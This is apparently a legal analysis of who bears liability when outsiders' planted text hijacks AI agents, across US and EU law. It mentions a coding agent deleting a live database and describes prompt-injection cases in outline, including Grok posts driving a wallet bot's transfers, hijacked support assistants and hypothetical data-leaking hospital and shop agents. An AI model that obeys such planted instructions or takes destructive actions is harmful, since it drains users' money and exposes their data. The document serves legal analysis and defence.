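Most specialists expect Section 230 to cover little AI output. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought its protections "almost certainly" don't extend to AI output. Congress could settle the matter, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a 2023 bill that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. Two groups of plaintiffs are suing xAI over sexual images that people made with Grok. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that one suit, by three teenagers from Tennessee, could test the limits of Section 230. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the parties in the other suit were still arguing in mid-2026 about which court should hear it.

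### Acting on the stranger's words

Suppose the agent reads the stranger's page and follows hidden instructions to send away its user's money. The user's complaint is about a payment, so the claim doesn't treat the company as a publisher or speaker. In *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), HomeAway and Airbnb invoked Section 230 against a city rule that barred them from processing bookings for unregistered holiday lets. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defence, holding that the rule concerned transactions and that the companies could obey it without monitoring or removing anyone's listing.

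Bankr is in a similar position. It could have capped transfers or asked for confirmation through another channel without altering or removing any posts on X. Its best reply would be that a duty to ignore Grok's posts is a duty to screen other people's content, which is a publisher's job. This is not very convincing, because Bankrbot could have declined to treat a post as a payment order while the post stayed online. Still, a victim's lawyer would do better to base the claim on the missing transfer limit than on a missing filter.

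Section 230 fits a data leak even less well. When the hospital's assistant forwards a patient's file, the stranger has supplied only the instruction, and the information that causes the harm comes from the hospital's own records.

Courts also seem unwilling to treat an AI agent's conduct as if no person were behind it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a hacking case that a person, not the agent, "accesses" a computer under federal law. Techdirt remarks that the hard part is identifying that person. The ruling didn't concern Section 230, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a company's agent merely passes along a stranger's message.

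Integrators can use AI to screen content without losing any Section 230 protection they already have. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that X kept its immunity even though it used generative AI for moderation, according to Crowell & Moring.

The defence has also become less useful to companies that qualify for it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before a court dismisses them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar complaint. A small integrator might settle a weak claim to avoid the cost. But a longer case also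 gives the victim of a prompt injection a chance to obtain the agent's logs.

### When knowledge of abuse makes a provider answerable

Even without immunity, a company is liable only if someone shows that it did wrong. One way is to argue that it helped the wrongdoer, but the US Supreme Court has recently made this *secondary liability* hard to establish against companies that serve the general public.

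*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that aiding a wrong means consciously taking part in it, and that the companies had offered terrorists the same services as everyone else, with algorithms that recommended content regardless of its nature. The justices left open claims against a provider that gives wrongdoers unusual help or is more closely connected to a particular attack.

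*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* is about copyright, to which Section 230 doesn't apply. Over two years, the internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 notices that subscribers were infringing copyright, and it cut off 32 of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended the infringement. Plaintiffs can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Thomas wrote that liability can't rest only on "knowledge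 of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

All nine justices in *Cox* agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available. IPWatchdog calls the decision 7–2, whereas AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) calls it unanimous.

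These cases would probably defeat a claim that Bankr or xAI had aided the thief. Bankr knew of the weakness, but nothing suggests it wanted anyone to exploit it, and Bankrbot isn't tailored to theft. The cases help much less against a claim that the company was itself careless. Cox's subscribers did their own copying over a connection Cox supplied, whereas Bankr's own software signed the transfer.

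A company may also be found to know about material that only its software has processed. The judge in *Bouck* accepted that, under California law, knowing that fraud occurs on a platform is not enough to make a company liable for aiding a particular fraud. But he thought a jury could find that Meta knew about these adverts because they had passed through its review system and were absurd on their face. Meta objected that no human had looked at them, which he called "confounding" because Meta had chosen to have software review them. Tushnet objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none, and Eric Goldman's blog criticises the judge for barely considering when a machine can "know" something.

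If a classifier flags a message to an AI agent as a likely prompt injection and the agent acts on it anyway, a victim could cite the flag as proof that the company knew about the attack. A company with no classifier would have no such record, but that is a bad reason to go without one, because leaving out an ordinary precaution is itself evidence of negligence.

### The EU's hosting exemption

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), unlike under Section 230, a company's protection depends on what it knows. Article 6 exempts a company that hosts information at a user's request from liability for that information, unless the company knows the content is illegal and doesn't act quickly to remove or block it. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal analysis.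 Lawyers call this system *notice and action*. AOL would have had to act on Zeran's complaint under such a rule.

Under Article 8, governments also cannot impose on hosts a general duty to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. A court can still order a host to stop a particular infringement, even if the host owes no damages.

The host must also be neutral. EU judges developed this condition in cases about Google's adverts and eBay's listings. A service can use the exemption if it merely stores and displays content, but not if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice treated helping sellers to optimise the presentation of their offers as an active role. Advantage+ Creative would presumably fail that test too.

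An AI assistant fits Article 6 poorly even apart from the question of neutrality. Unlike someone who posts on X and so asks X to store the post, a person who hides instructions in their own web page hasn't asked the assistant's operator to store anything, and may never have heard of the assistant.

### Two German rulings on AI answers

German courts have already had to decide whether an AI answer is the company's own statement. In LG München I (2026), decided by a Munich regional court on 28 May, two publishing companies sought an injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When users typed one publisher's trading name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then described the business as known for dubious practices and linked it to unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that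 didn't mention either publisher.

Google argued that it had only displayed third parties' information. The Munich judges disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes what Google did as "authorship rather than retrieval". The judges added that Google alone could influence the algorithms and that it could have compared the overview with its sources. German courts spare search engines a general duty to check their results because the internet would be hard to use without search engines. The judges did not extend that reasoning to AI overviews, because people can manage without them.

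Not all of this reasoning would apply to a planted lie. Comparing the overview with its sources would not expose the lie, because the lie would be in the source. The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to sue if Google escaped liability, since no third party had made the statement. With a planted lie, a third party did make the statement, although the victim may be unable to find them. Google would have to rely on those differences, because most readers would still take an answer that endorses the lie in its own words as Google's statement.

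A few days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). AI Overviews had named a company's perfumes and recommended cheaper imitations. The court held that Google hadn't used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, because the overviews largely followed the ordinary search results, each statement had a link, and a reasonable user would understand that Google doesn't sell perfume. The two judgments don't contradict each other, since trademark law covers a narrower question than the law on reputation. They suggest that a company is more likely to be treated as an intermediary if its AI sticks closely to the sources and attributes each claim.

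The Munich ruling isn't final. Google told Reuters in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. But The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* notes that Google didn't explain how to distinguish such errors from the way the feature generally works.

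### Data protection duties that override the exemption

In December 2025 the EU's highest court held in *Russmedia* that a host can't use its exemption to escape data protection law (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In 2018 an unidentified person placed an advert on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host.

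Acting within an hour would normally satisfy notice and action. But the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a *controller* of the personal data in the advert, meaning a party that helps to decide why and how the data is used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore required it, before publication, to identify adverts containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against copying. The judgment was based on an older directive, but Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the same exemption and the ban on general monitoring are now in the DSA. Reed Smith expects platforms to focus less on reacting to complaints and more on preventing violations.

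*Russmedia* resembles a prompt injection case in that an anonymous outsider committed the wrong and the company acted promptly once it knew. If the hospital's assistant sent a patient's file to a stranger, neither the hospital nor the software firm could defend against a GDPR claim by calling itself a host. Each one's duties would depend on its role under the GDPR, and a software firm that only handles data on the hospital's instructions has fewer than the hospital.

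The judgment concerned the publication of adverts, and the court didn't consider AI agents, but the check it required would be useful in an agent. Before publishing the advert, Russmedia had to find out whether the advertiser was entitled to publish the woman's data. Meta's support assistant lacked a similar check on email addresses.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA also puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU by October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service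 which writes answers instead of listing links should still count as a search engine, and the Commission evidently agreed.

By the time of the designation, ChatGPT's search had reached 159.1 million users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because many conversations don't involve a web search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a related system, but this is unsettled.

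OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its obligations for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Under Article 34, the assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, which ought to include pages planted to mislead ChatGPT's search. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but a user who relied on a planted lie would have to link the loss to a specific breach by OpenAI.

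None of this makes OpenAI an intermediary for what ChatGPT writes. The designation adds duties but no new exemption. Google Search has had the same status since 2023, and it did not protect Google in the Munich case.

### How far the comparison with platforms holds

Platform law, at least in Europe, holds that a company's duties should grow with what it knows about an abuse and what it can do to stop it, a principle that suits AI agents well. Bankr had both the knowledge and the ability in the Grok case. The *Starbuck* judge took a similar view of notice, accepting two letters that Google's legal department had received before any of the 22 statements as possible evidence that Google knew its AI was producing falsehoods about Starbuck.

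But notice has to work differently for an agent. A libel does more damage the longer it stays online, so taking it down within an hour helps the victim. A cryptocurrency transfer is practically irreversible within seconds, so removing the stranger's post afterwards does not help the victim. A report to the company can protect only later customers, and only if the company treats it as evidence of a weakness in the system rather than one bad message.

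Neutrality is much harder to apply to a company whose AI acts on a stranger's words. A forum treats every post the same way, by displaying it. An integrator chooses to let some text trigger a payment or a password reset, and it builds the connection because that is what it sells. The defect the victim complains of is itself a kind of neutrality, since the model treats a thief's text like any other.

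Intermediary law also assumes a speaker with an audience. The restaurant suffers because people read the stranger's lie and believe it. In a wallet theft, perhaps no human reads the stranger's words before the money is gone. The words cause harm only because the company's software treats them as an order, so it makes little sense to say the company merely carried them.

The free speech reasons for the liability shield mostly don't apply either. Forum owners who fear liability delete lawful posts, but an agent that refuses to pay a thief doesn't suppress anyone's speech. The case against general monitoring is weaker too, because an agent already has to process every message it acts on.

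Those reasons still have some weight when an assistant tells people what others have written. If operators were liable for every planted lie, they might summarise only large, established publishers, and small websites would lose readers through no fault of their own. Many products both report and act. For example, an email assistant might summarise a supplier's message and then pay the attached invoice. A court could sensibly protect the company from liability for a false claim in the summary while holding it to ordinary standards of care for the payment.

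## What do product liability and AI regulation require of developers and integrators?

Under product liability law, a manufacturer generally has to pay if its defective product hurts someone, even if it took every reasonable precaution. From December 2026, EU law applies this rule to software, including AI systems, and doesn't let a manufacturer pay less because a criminal exploited the defect. That should help victims who can't find the criminal, but the rule covers few of the losses that manipulated agents have caused so far. The EU AI Act addresses these attacks more directly, though most of its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems and haven't taken effect yet. For now, European victims will often do better under data protection law.

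### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product, which settles a question lawyers argued over under the 1985 law it replaces. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so the Directive probably doesn't cover an AI summary that repeats a planted lie about a restaurant.

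The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Bankrbot and Meta's support assistant were both in use well before then, so the old law governs them. An update can bring an older system under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. This generally means the update changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous. Giving an existing chatbot control of customers' wallets might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

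EU directives take effect through national statutes, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, victims there have no claim against the company under the new rules, because a directive alone doesn't create duties between private parties. They might have a claim against the state for the delay. National laws should differ little, since the Directive mostly forbids countries from offering more or less protection than it does, but countries can still decide, for example, whether to compensate distress.

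### When is a manipulated agent defective?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A court judging Bankrbot would therefore have to consider what Grok might post. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

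A developer's best argument is that nobody can rightly expect a model to resist every injection, since no company has built one that does. This argument may well succeed for the model alone. It is much weaker for a finished wallet agent, because customers don't expect a stranger's post to empty their wallets, and the integrator can prevent that without a perfect model. Nor is a warning enough to avoid liability, since the European Union explains in the recitals that manufacturers can't do so by listing every conceivable side effect.

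The Directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Developers can't use it for prompt injection, which is already well known, even though nobody knows how to remove it.

A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a wallet service isn't liable just for using last year's model when a newer one resists more attacks. But a manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects caused by a missing security update, even if they appear after the sale. This rule suits AI agents because attackers keep finding new ways to phrase an injection.

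Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard for someone who has never seen the agent's logs. The Directive helps them in several ways:

- Once the victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks logs required by law falls under the first of these.
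- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works inside.

The company can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has, so a firm that routinely erases its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over. In that case, no presumption follows unless another law required the firm to keep the records.

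### Who pays, and who can recover the money

In the hospital example, the software firm is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the laboratory is the manufacturer of a component, the model. The firm is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. The laboratory is liable only if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. When both are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from either.

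Unlike the integrator, the developer can also escape liability as a component maker if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. If an integrator let its agent send money or files to any address, the developer would presumably argue that this design caused the defect. Victims can sue both companies under the Directive, but this defence puts more of the risk on the integrator. If the integrator builds on a free model released outside any commercial activity, it bears all the risk, because the Directive doesn't apply to such software.

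Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink when a third party's act helped cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In the earlier example of a $200,000 loss, neither company could deduct the thief's 70% share. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the payment, for instance by carelessly failing to install a security update.

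However, Article 13 applies only once the victim has established a defect. A company can still argue that its agent was as safe as anyone could expect and that the attacker was unusually clever. Courts will probably still consider the attacker's ingenuity when deciding whether the agent was defective, but not as an excuse for a defect once it is established.

A company that has paid a victim can try to recover some of the money from the other companies involved, under national law. A special EU rule allows a manufacturer to waive this right against a small company that supplies it with software. The legislators evidently had in mind a small supplier and a large manufacturer, but in AI products a small integrator often depends on one of the world's richest companies. A developer can't use the liability cap in its terms of service against an injured person, but the Directive doesn't stop it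 from using the cap against the integrator.

### Which losses count?

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so companies such as Bankr and xAI could not. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damaged or destroyed property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Purely financial losses and privacy breaches don't trigger liability by themselves. The table applies these rules to actions that an outsider's text might cause a defective agent to take.

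| What the agent does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a person's tokens to a thief | Not covered | The tokens still exist, undamaged |
| Deletes the only key to a person's private wallet | Covered | Destroyed data, plus the financial loss that follows |
| Gives a stranger control of a private Instagram account | Not covered | Loss of access and privacy only |
| Deletes the private photographs in that account | Covered, unless the owner can restore them free of charge | Destroyed data |
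| Sends a patient's file to a stranger | Not covered, unless the patient suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Breach of privacy |
| Changes a prescription and injures the patient | Covered | Personal injury |

The owner of the stolen tokens in the first row probably has no claim under the Directive, because it covers "damage to, or destruction of" property, doesn't mention theft, and excludes pure economic loss. A court could decide otherwise if the victim's lawyer argued that, for the owner, theft amounts to destruction. The result is rather arbitrary, since the owner has a claim if an attacker gets the agent to delete the wallet's key, but probably not if the attacker gets it to empty the wallet.

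The Directive's exclusion of professional data rules out many other claims. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, according to the newsletter secureagentics. No outsider had manipulated the agent, but even if one had, the database's owner would have no claim under the Directive because the data was for business. Data used partly for work is also excluded, so an influencer would probably get no compensation if a hijacker deleted their posts.

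Victims can still sue under other laws, such as negligence or contract. But the Directive is clearest about the attacker's role in cases of injury and destroyed data, while attackers so far have mostly taken money, accounts and information.

### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act regulates how companies build and run AI systems, and authorities enforce it with fines. It doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. Most of its detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in medical devices and other regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The list doesn't include wallet bots or password-reset assistants.

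Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how the systems behave by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general wording seems to cover it. The measures only have to be appropriate to the risk, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. It also isn't entirely clear who counts as unauthorised. The people who hijacked Instagram accounts had permission to chat with the assistant, but they ought to count as unauthorised because they had no permission to take other people's accounts.

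Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If they notice a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately. The logging rule wouldn't have applied to Meta's assistant, but six months of logs would have covered all of the Instagram hijackings.

Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this article to specify what the original provider must still give the new one: sufficient technical documentation, access for testing and disclosure of "known limitations and failure modes". A breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

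Integrators need this kind of disclosure when a developer reports its best benchmark result prominently and a regression quietly. If a software firm turns a chatbot into a triage tool, the known failure modes disclosed to the firm should include how often planted text misleads the chatbot in similar work. But the original provider has no duty under this rule if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious developer can easily add that statement to its terms. A separate paragraph may close part of this gap by requiring anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give.

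The same amendment postponed most of these duties. Articles 15, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, will then count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

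Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators documentation of what their models can and can't do, whether or not the product is high-risk. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack and report serious incidents. These duties help the integrator of a wallet agent more than any of the high-risk rules do.

A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 goes further. Companies may not offer an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The EU expects those safeguards to account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and providers must respond to reported misuse. A deployer who uses the system to make such images also breaks the law. No equally specific rule applies to AI agents that move money.

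### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for everything else.

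The word "indirectly" should mean that a provider has to report harm even if a criminal exploited the flaw to cause it. Meta's defence that its tool functioned as intended wouldn't be enough to avoid reporting, because an incident doesn't have to be a malfunction. But the harm must have happened. If a nurse notices that planted text has changed a dose and corrects it in time, the provider doesn't have to report it, even though the next nurse may miss the same change.

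The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the July amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty appears to apply to almost no systems until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to interpret the duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

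The amendment also divided supervision between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms. That would include Grok on X and Meta's assistant. National authorities supervise integrators that use someone else's model, such as the hospital's software firm. When the AI Office investigates a breach of the Act, it can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. Such an order could preserve the logs that outside investigators of the Grok theft never saw, if it came before the company deleted them.

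### Leaked personal data

The GDPR applies to every AI system that handles personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. Most of its duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, has fewer duties. When a hospital uses an assistant to deal with patients' emails, the hospital is the controller. The software firm is normally a processor, and so is the laboratory if the data passes through its servers. If the firm runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the laboratory handles none of the patients' data and has neither role.

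The controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor must alert only the controller, without undue delay. A secureagentics newsletter on the UK's version of the GDPR gives the example of an AI support agent that emails a customer's medical history to a stranger after a prompt injection. The deployer has to report the breach and, in secureagentics' view, mostly can't shift the blame to the model's developer.

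According to the newsletter, the UK's data protection regulator doubted in January 2026 that leaving governance to end users would always be workable, and suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build in robust controls. That would make sense for prompt injection, because a hospital can limit what its assistant may send but can't retrain the model.

Data controllers can't escape liability just by blaming a hacker. After criminals published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that a controller must prove it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. It also held that fear of future misuse can count as damage. But a successful attack does not itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate. In practice, the ruling comes close to Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, and it covers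 the leaks that the Directive does not.

### A hijacked shop assistant

Suppose a Dutch furniture shop builds a customer service agent on an American developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers. The agent goes live in January 2027. A stranger then sends the agent a message with hidden instructions below a complaint about a broken table, and the agent follows them and emails the names, addresses and orders of 5,000 customers to an outside address.

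The shop is the integrator, the deployer and the GDPR controller. It has 72 hours to notify the Dutch authority and may have to write to its customers. Customers can claim compensation, and the shop would struggle to prove that it was in no way responsible if it had let the agent email their records to any address. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be reasonable for loss of control over personal data alone. If all 5,000 customers received that much, the shop would owe €500,000.

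The developer is a processor, so it is liable only if it broke a processor's duties or acted against the shop's instructions. A customer could argue that it acted against them because the model on its servers followed a stranger's instructions instead of the shop's. The developer would reply that the shop had instructed it to run the model on whatever text the shop sent, and that it did so. No court appears to have decided the point. If the developer is liable, each customer can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can ask the other for its share. But the cap in the developer's standard terms could limit what the shop recovers from the developer to a year's fees.

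The Product Liability Directive adds no claim for the leak itself. It would apply if the agent had also deleted photographs of their homes that customers had saved with the shop. The shop counts as a manufacturer because it built the agent for its own use, and the developer counts as the maker of a component. Customers without copies of their photographs could sue either company, and neither could reduce the claim by blaming the stranger. The developer's best defence would be that the shop's design gave the agent power to delete files it only needed to read.

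The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the shop's agent, even after 2027, because ordinary customer service isn't a high-risk use. If the agent also assessed customers' credit, it would be high-risk. But because it went live before December 2027, when the duties begin to apply, they would cover it only if the shop significantly changed its design after that. The shop would then have to meet Article 15 as the agent's provider, and a similar leak later might count as a serious incident, since it could breach data protection obligations that protect a fundamental right. The shop would have to report that leak to the authorities within 15 days under the AI Act and within 72 hours under the GDPR.

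### Product claims in the United States

American product liability law is mostly state law that courts developed for physical goods. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an AI agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions or hadn't been tested for foreseeable misuse. They may also argue that the vendor failed to warn about security risks. Plaintiffs and state attorneys general already use such theories in lawsuits over chatbots, partly to avoid Section 230. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards.

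Courts have begun to accept product liability claims against AI companies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the claims never went to a jury. A victim of prompt injection could use the same distinction, because the lack of a payment limit, for example, is clearly a matter of design.

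In a design case, the court will usually ask whether a safer design was feasible. Bankr would struggle to argue that none was, because its own earlier agent blocked Grok's posts. The model's developer is in a better position, since no known training method removes a model's weakness to manipulation. A plaintiff could point to an architecture like CaMeL, but the integrator would normally have to build it. American product law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so a claim for stolen tokens may face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

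Several proposals would put more of the burden on developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model state bill that would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters it. Prompt injection doesn't alter the model, and the industry expects it, so the developer would still count as the manufacturer. Victims could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The bill would also void business contracts that shift a developer's liability onto others, which the EU's Directive does not do.

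The AI LEAD Act, a proposed federal law, would make unreasonable limits on a developer's liability unenforceable. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Act could also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek repayment of the developer's share, though it would recover little from a bankrupt company.

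### Incident laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds in California's definition, which New York adopted in the final version of its law. None of them fits a typical attack by an outsider:

- *Stolen or altered model weights* count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Most outsiders never touch the weights.
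- *Harm from a catastrophic risk* has a very high threshold. California defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- *Loss of control* over a model also requires death or bodily injury.
- *Deception by a model* counts only if the model deceives its own developer to escape controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. An injected agent normally works against its user.

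California's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system that, without meaningful human oversight, commits what would be theft if a human did it. That describes Bankrbot fairly well, but a theft counts only if a single attack takes more than $1 billion, which is over 5,000 times the amount stolen in the Grok theft.

These thresholds are reasonable for laws about catastrophes, and a regulator that received a report of every successful injection might overlook the important ones. But the laws also apply only to developers of frontier models. Neither law requires an integrator like Bankr, which controlled the missing block, to report an incident, however large the loss.

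### Would an injected action be "unintended"?

The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, comes closer to addressing these attacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Whether this includes prompt injection depends on whose intention matters. When planted text makes an agent empty a wallet, the thief intends the transfer, but the developer, the integrator and the user do not. The developer would be liable under this clause if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, but not if the thief's intention is enough to make the transfer intended.

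The first reading seems more natural in a law about developers. The second would defeat much of the law's purpose, because manipulation is one of the main ways models go wrong. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that an action still counts as unintended when an outsider induces it.

The Grok theft would be a difficult case even then. If Grok only translated a message, it did what xAI built it to do. The unintended action was Bankrbot's transfer, so the clause would apply to the company that developed the model behind Bankrbot, which had no part in deciding to trust Grok's posts. It is also unclear whether a service's own customer is a "third party". A hospital patient probably is, but a person who signed up for a wallet agent and lost their savings may not be.

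A clause that covers only developers would also do little to make integrators set sensible limits. If the developer had to pay for every theft, the integrator would have less reason to add a safeguard like the $100 payment limit in the earlier example. This might not be so if the developer could recover the money from the integrator or refuse to supply integrators that left out such limits.

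## Who must disclose and fix the weakness?

A court can order a company to pay for a theft without requiring anyone to fix the agent that allowed it, and the next thief may only need to reuse the same text. Security specialists treat repair as separate from blame, so someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software reports it to whoever maintains the faulty component. This has worked for AI products when a company accepted that the flaw was its own, as Microsoft did with its Copilot assistant in 2025. It works much less well when the weakness is a model's general tendency to follow instructions in text, because companies can then disagree about whether there is anything to fix.

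### How a flaw gets reported and repaired

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a finder reports a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it later. Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in an email can make the hospital's assistant forward a patient's file. She writes to the software firm that built the assistant (the *vendor*, in security terms) with enough evidence for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The firm confirms the flaw, starts repairing it, and agrees with her on a publication date. She keeps the flaw private until then, because publishing early would show thieves how to exploit it.

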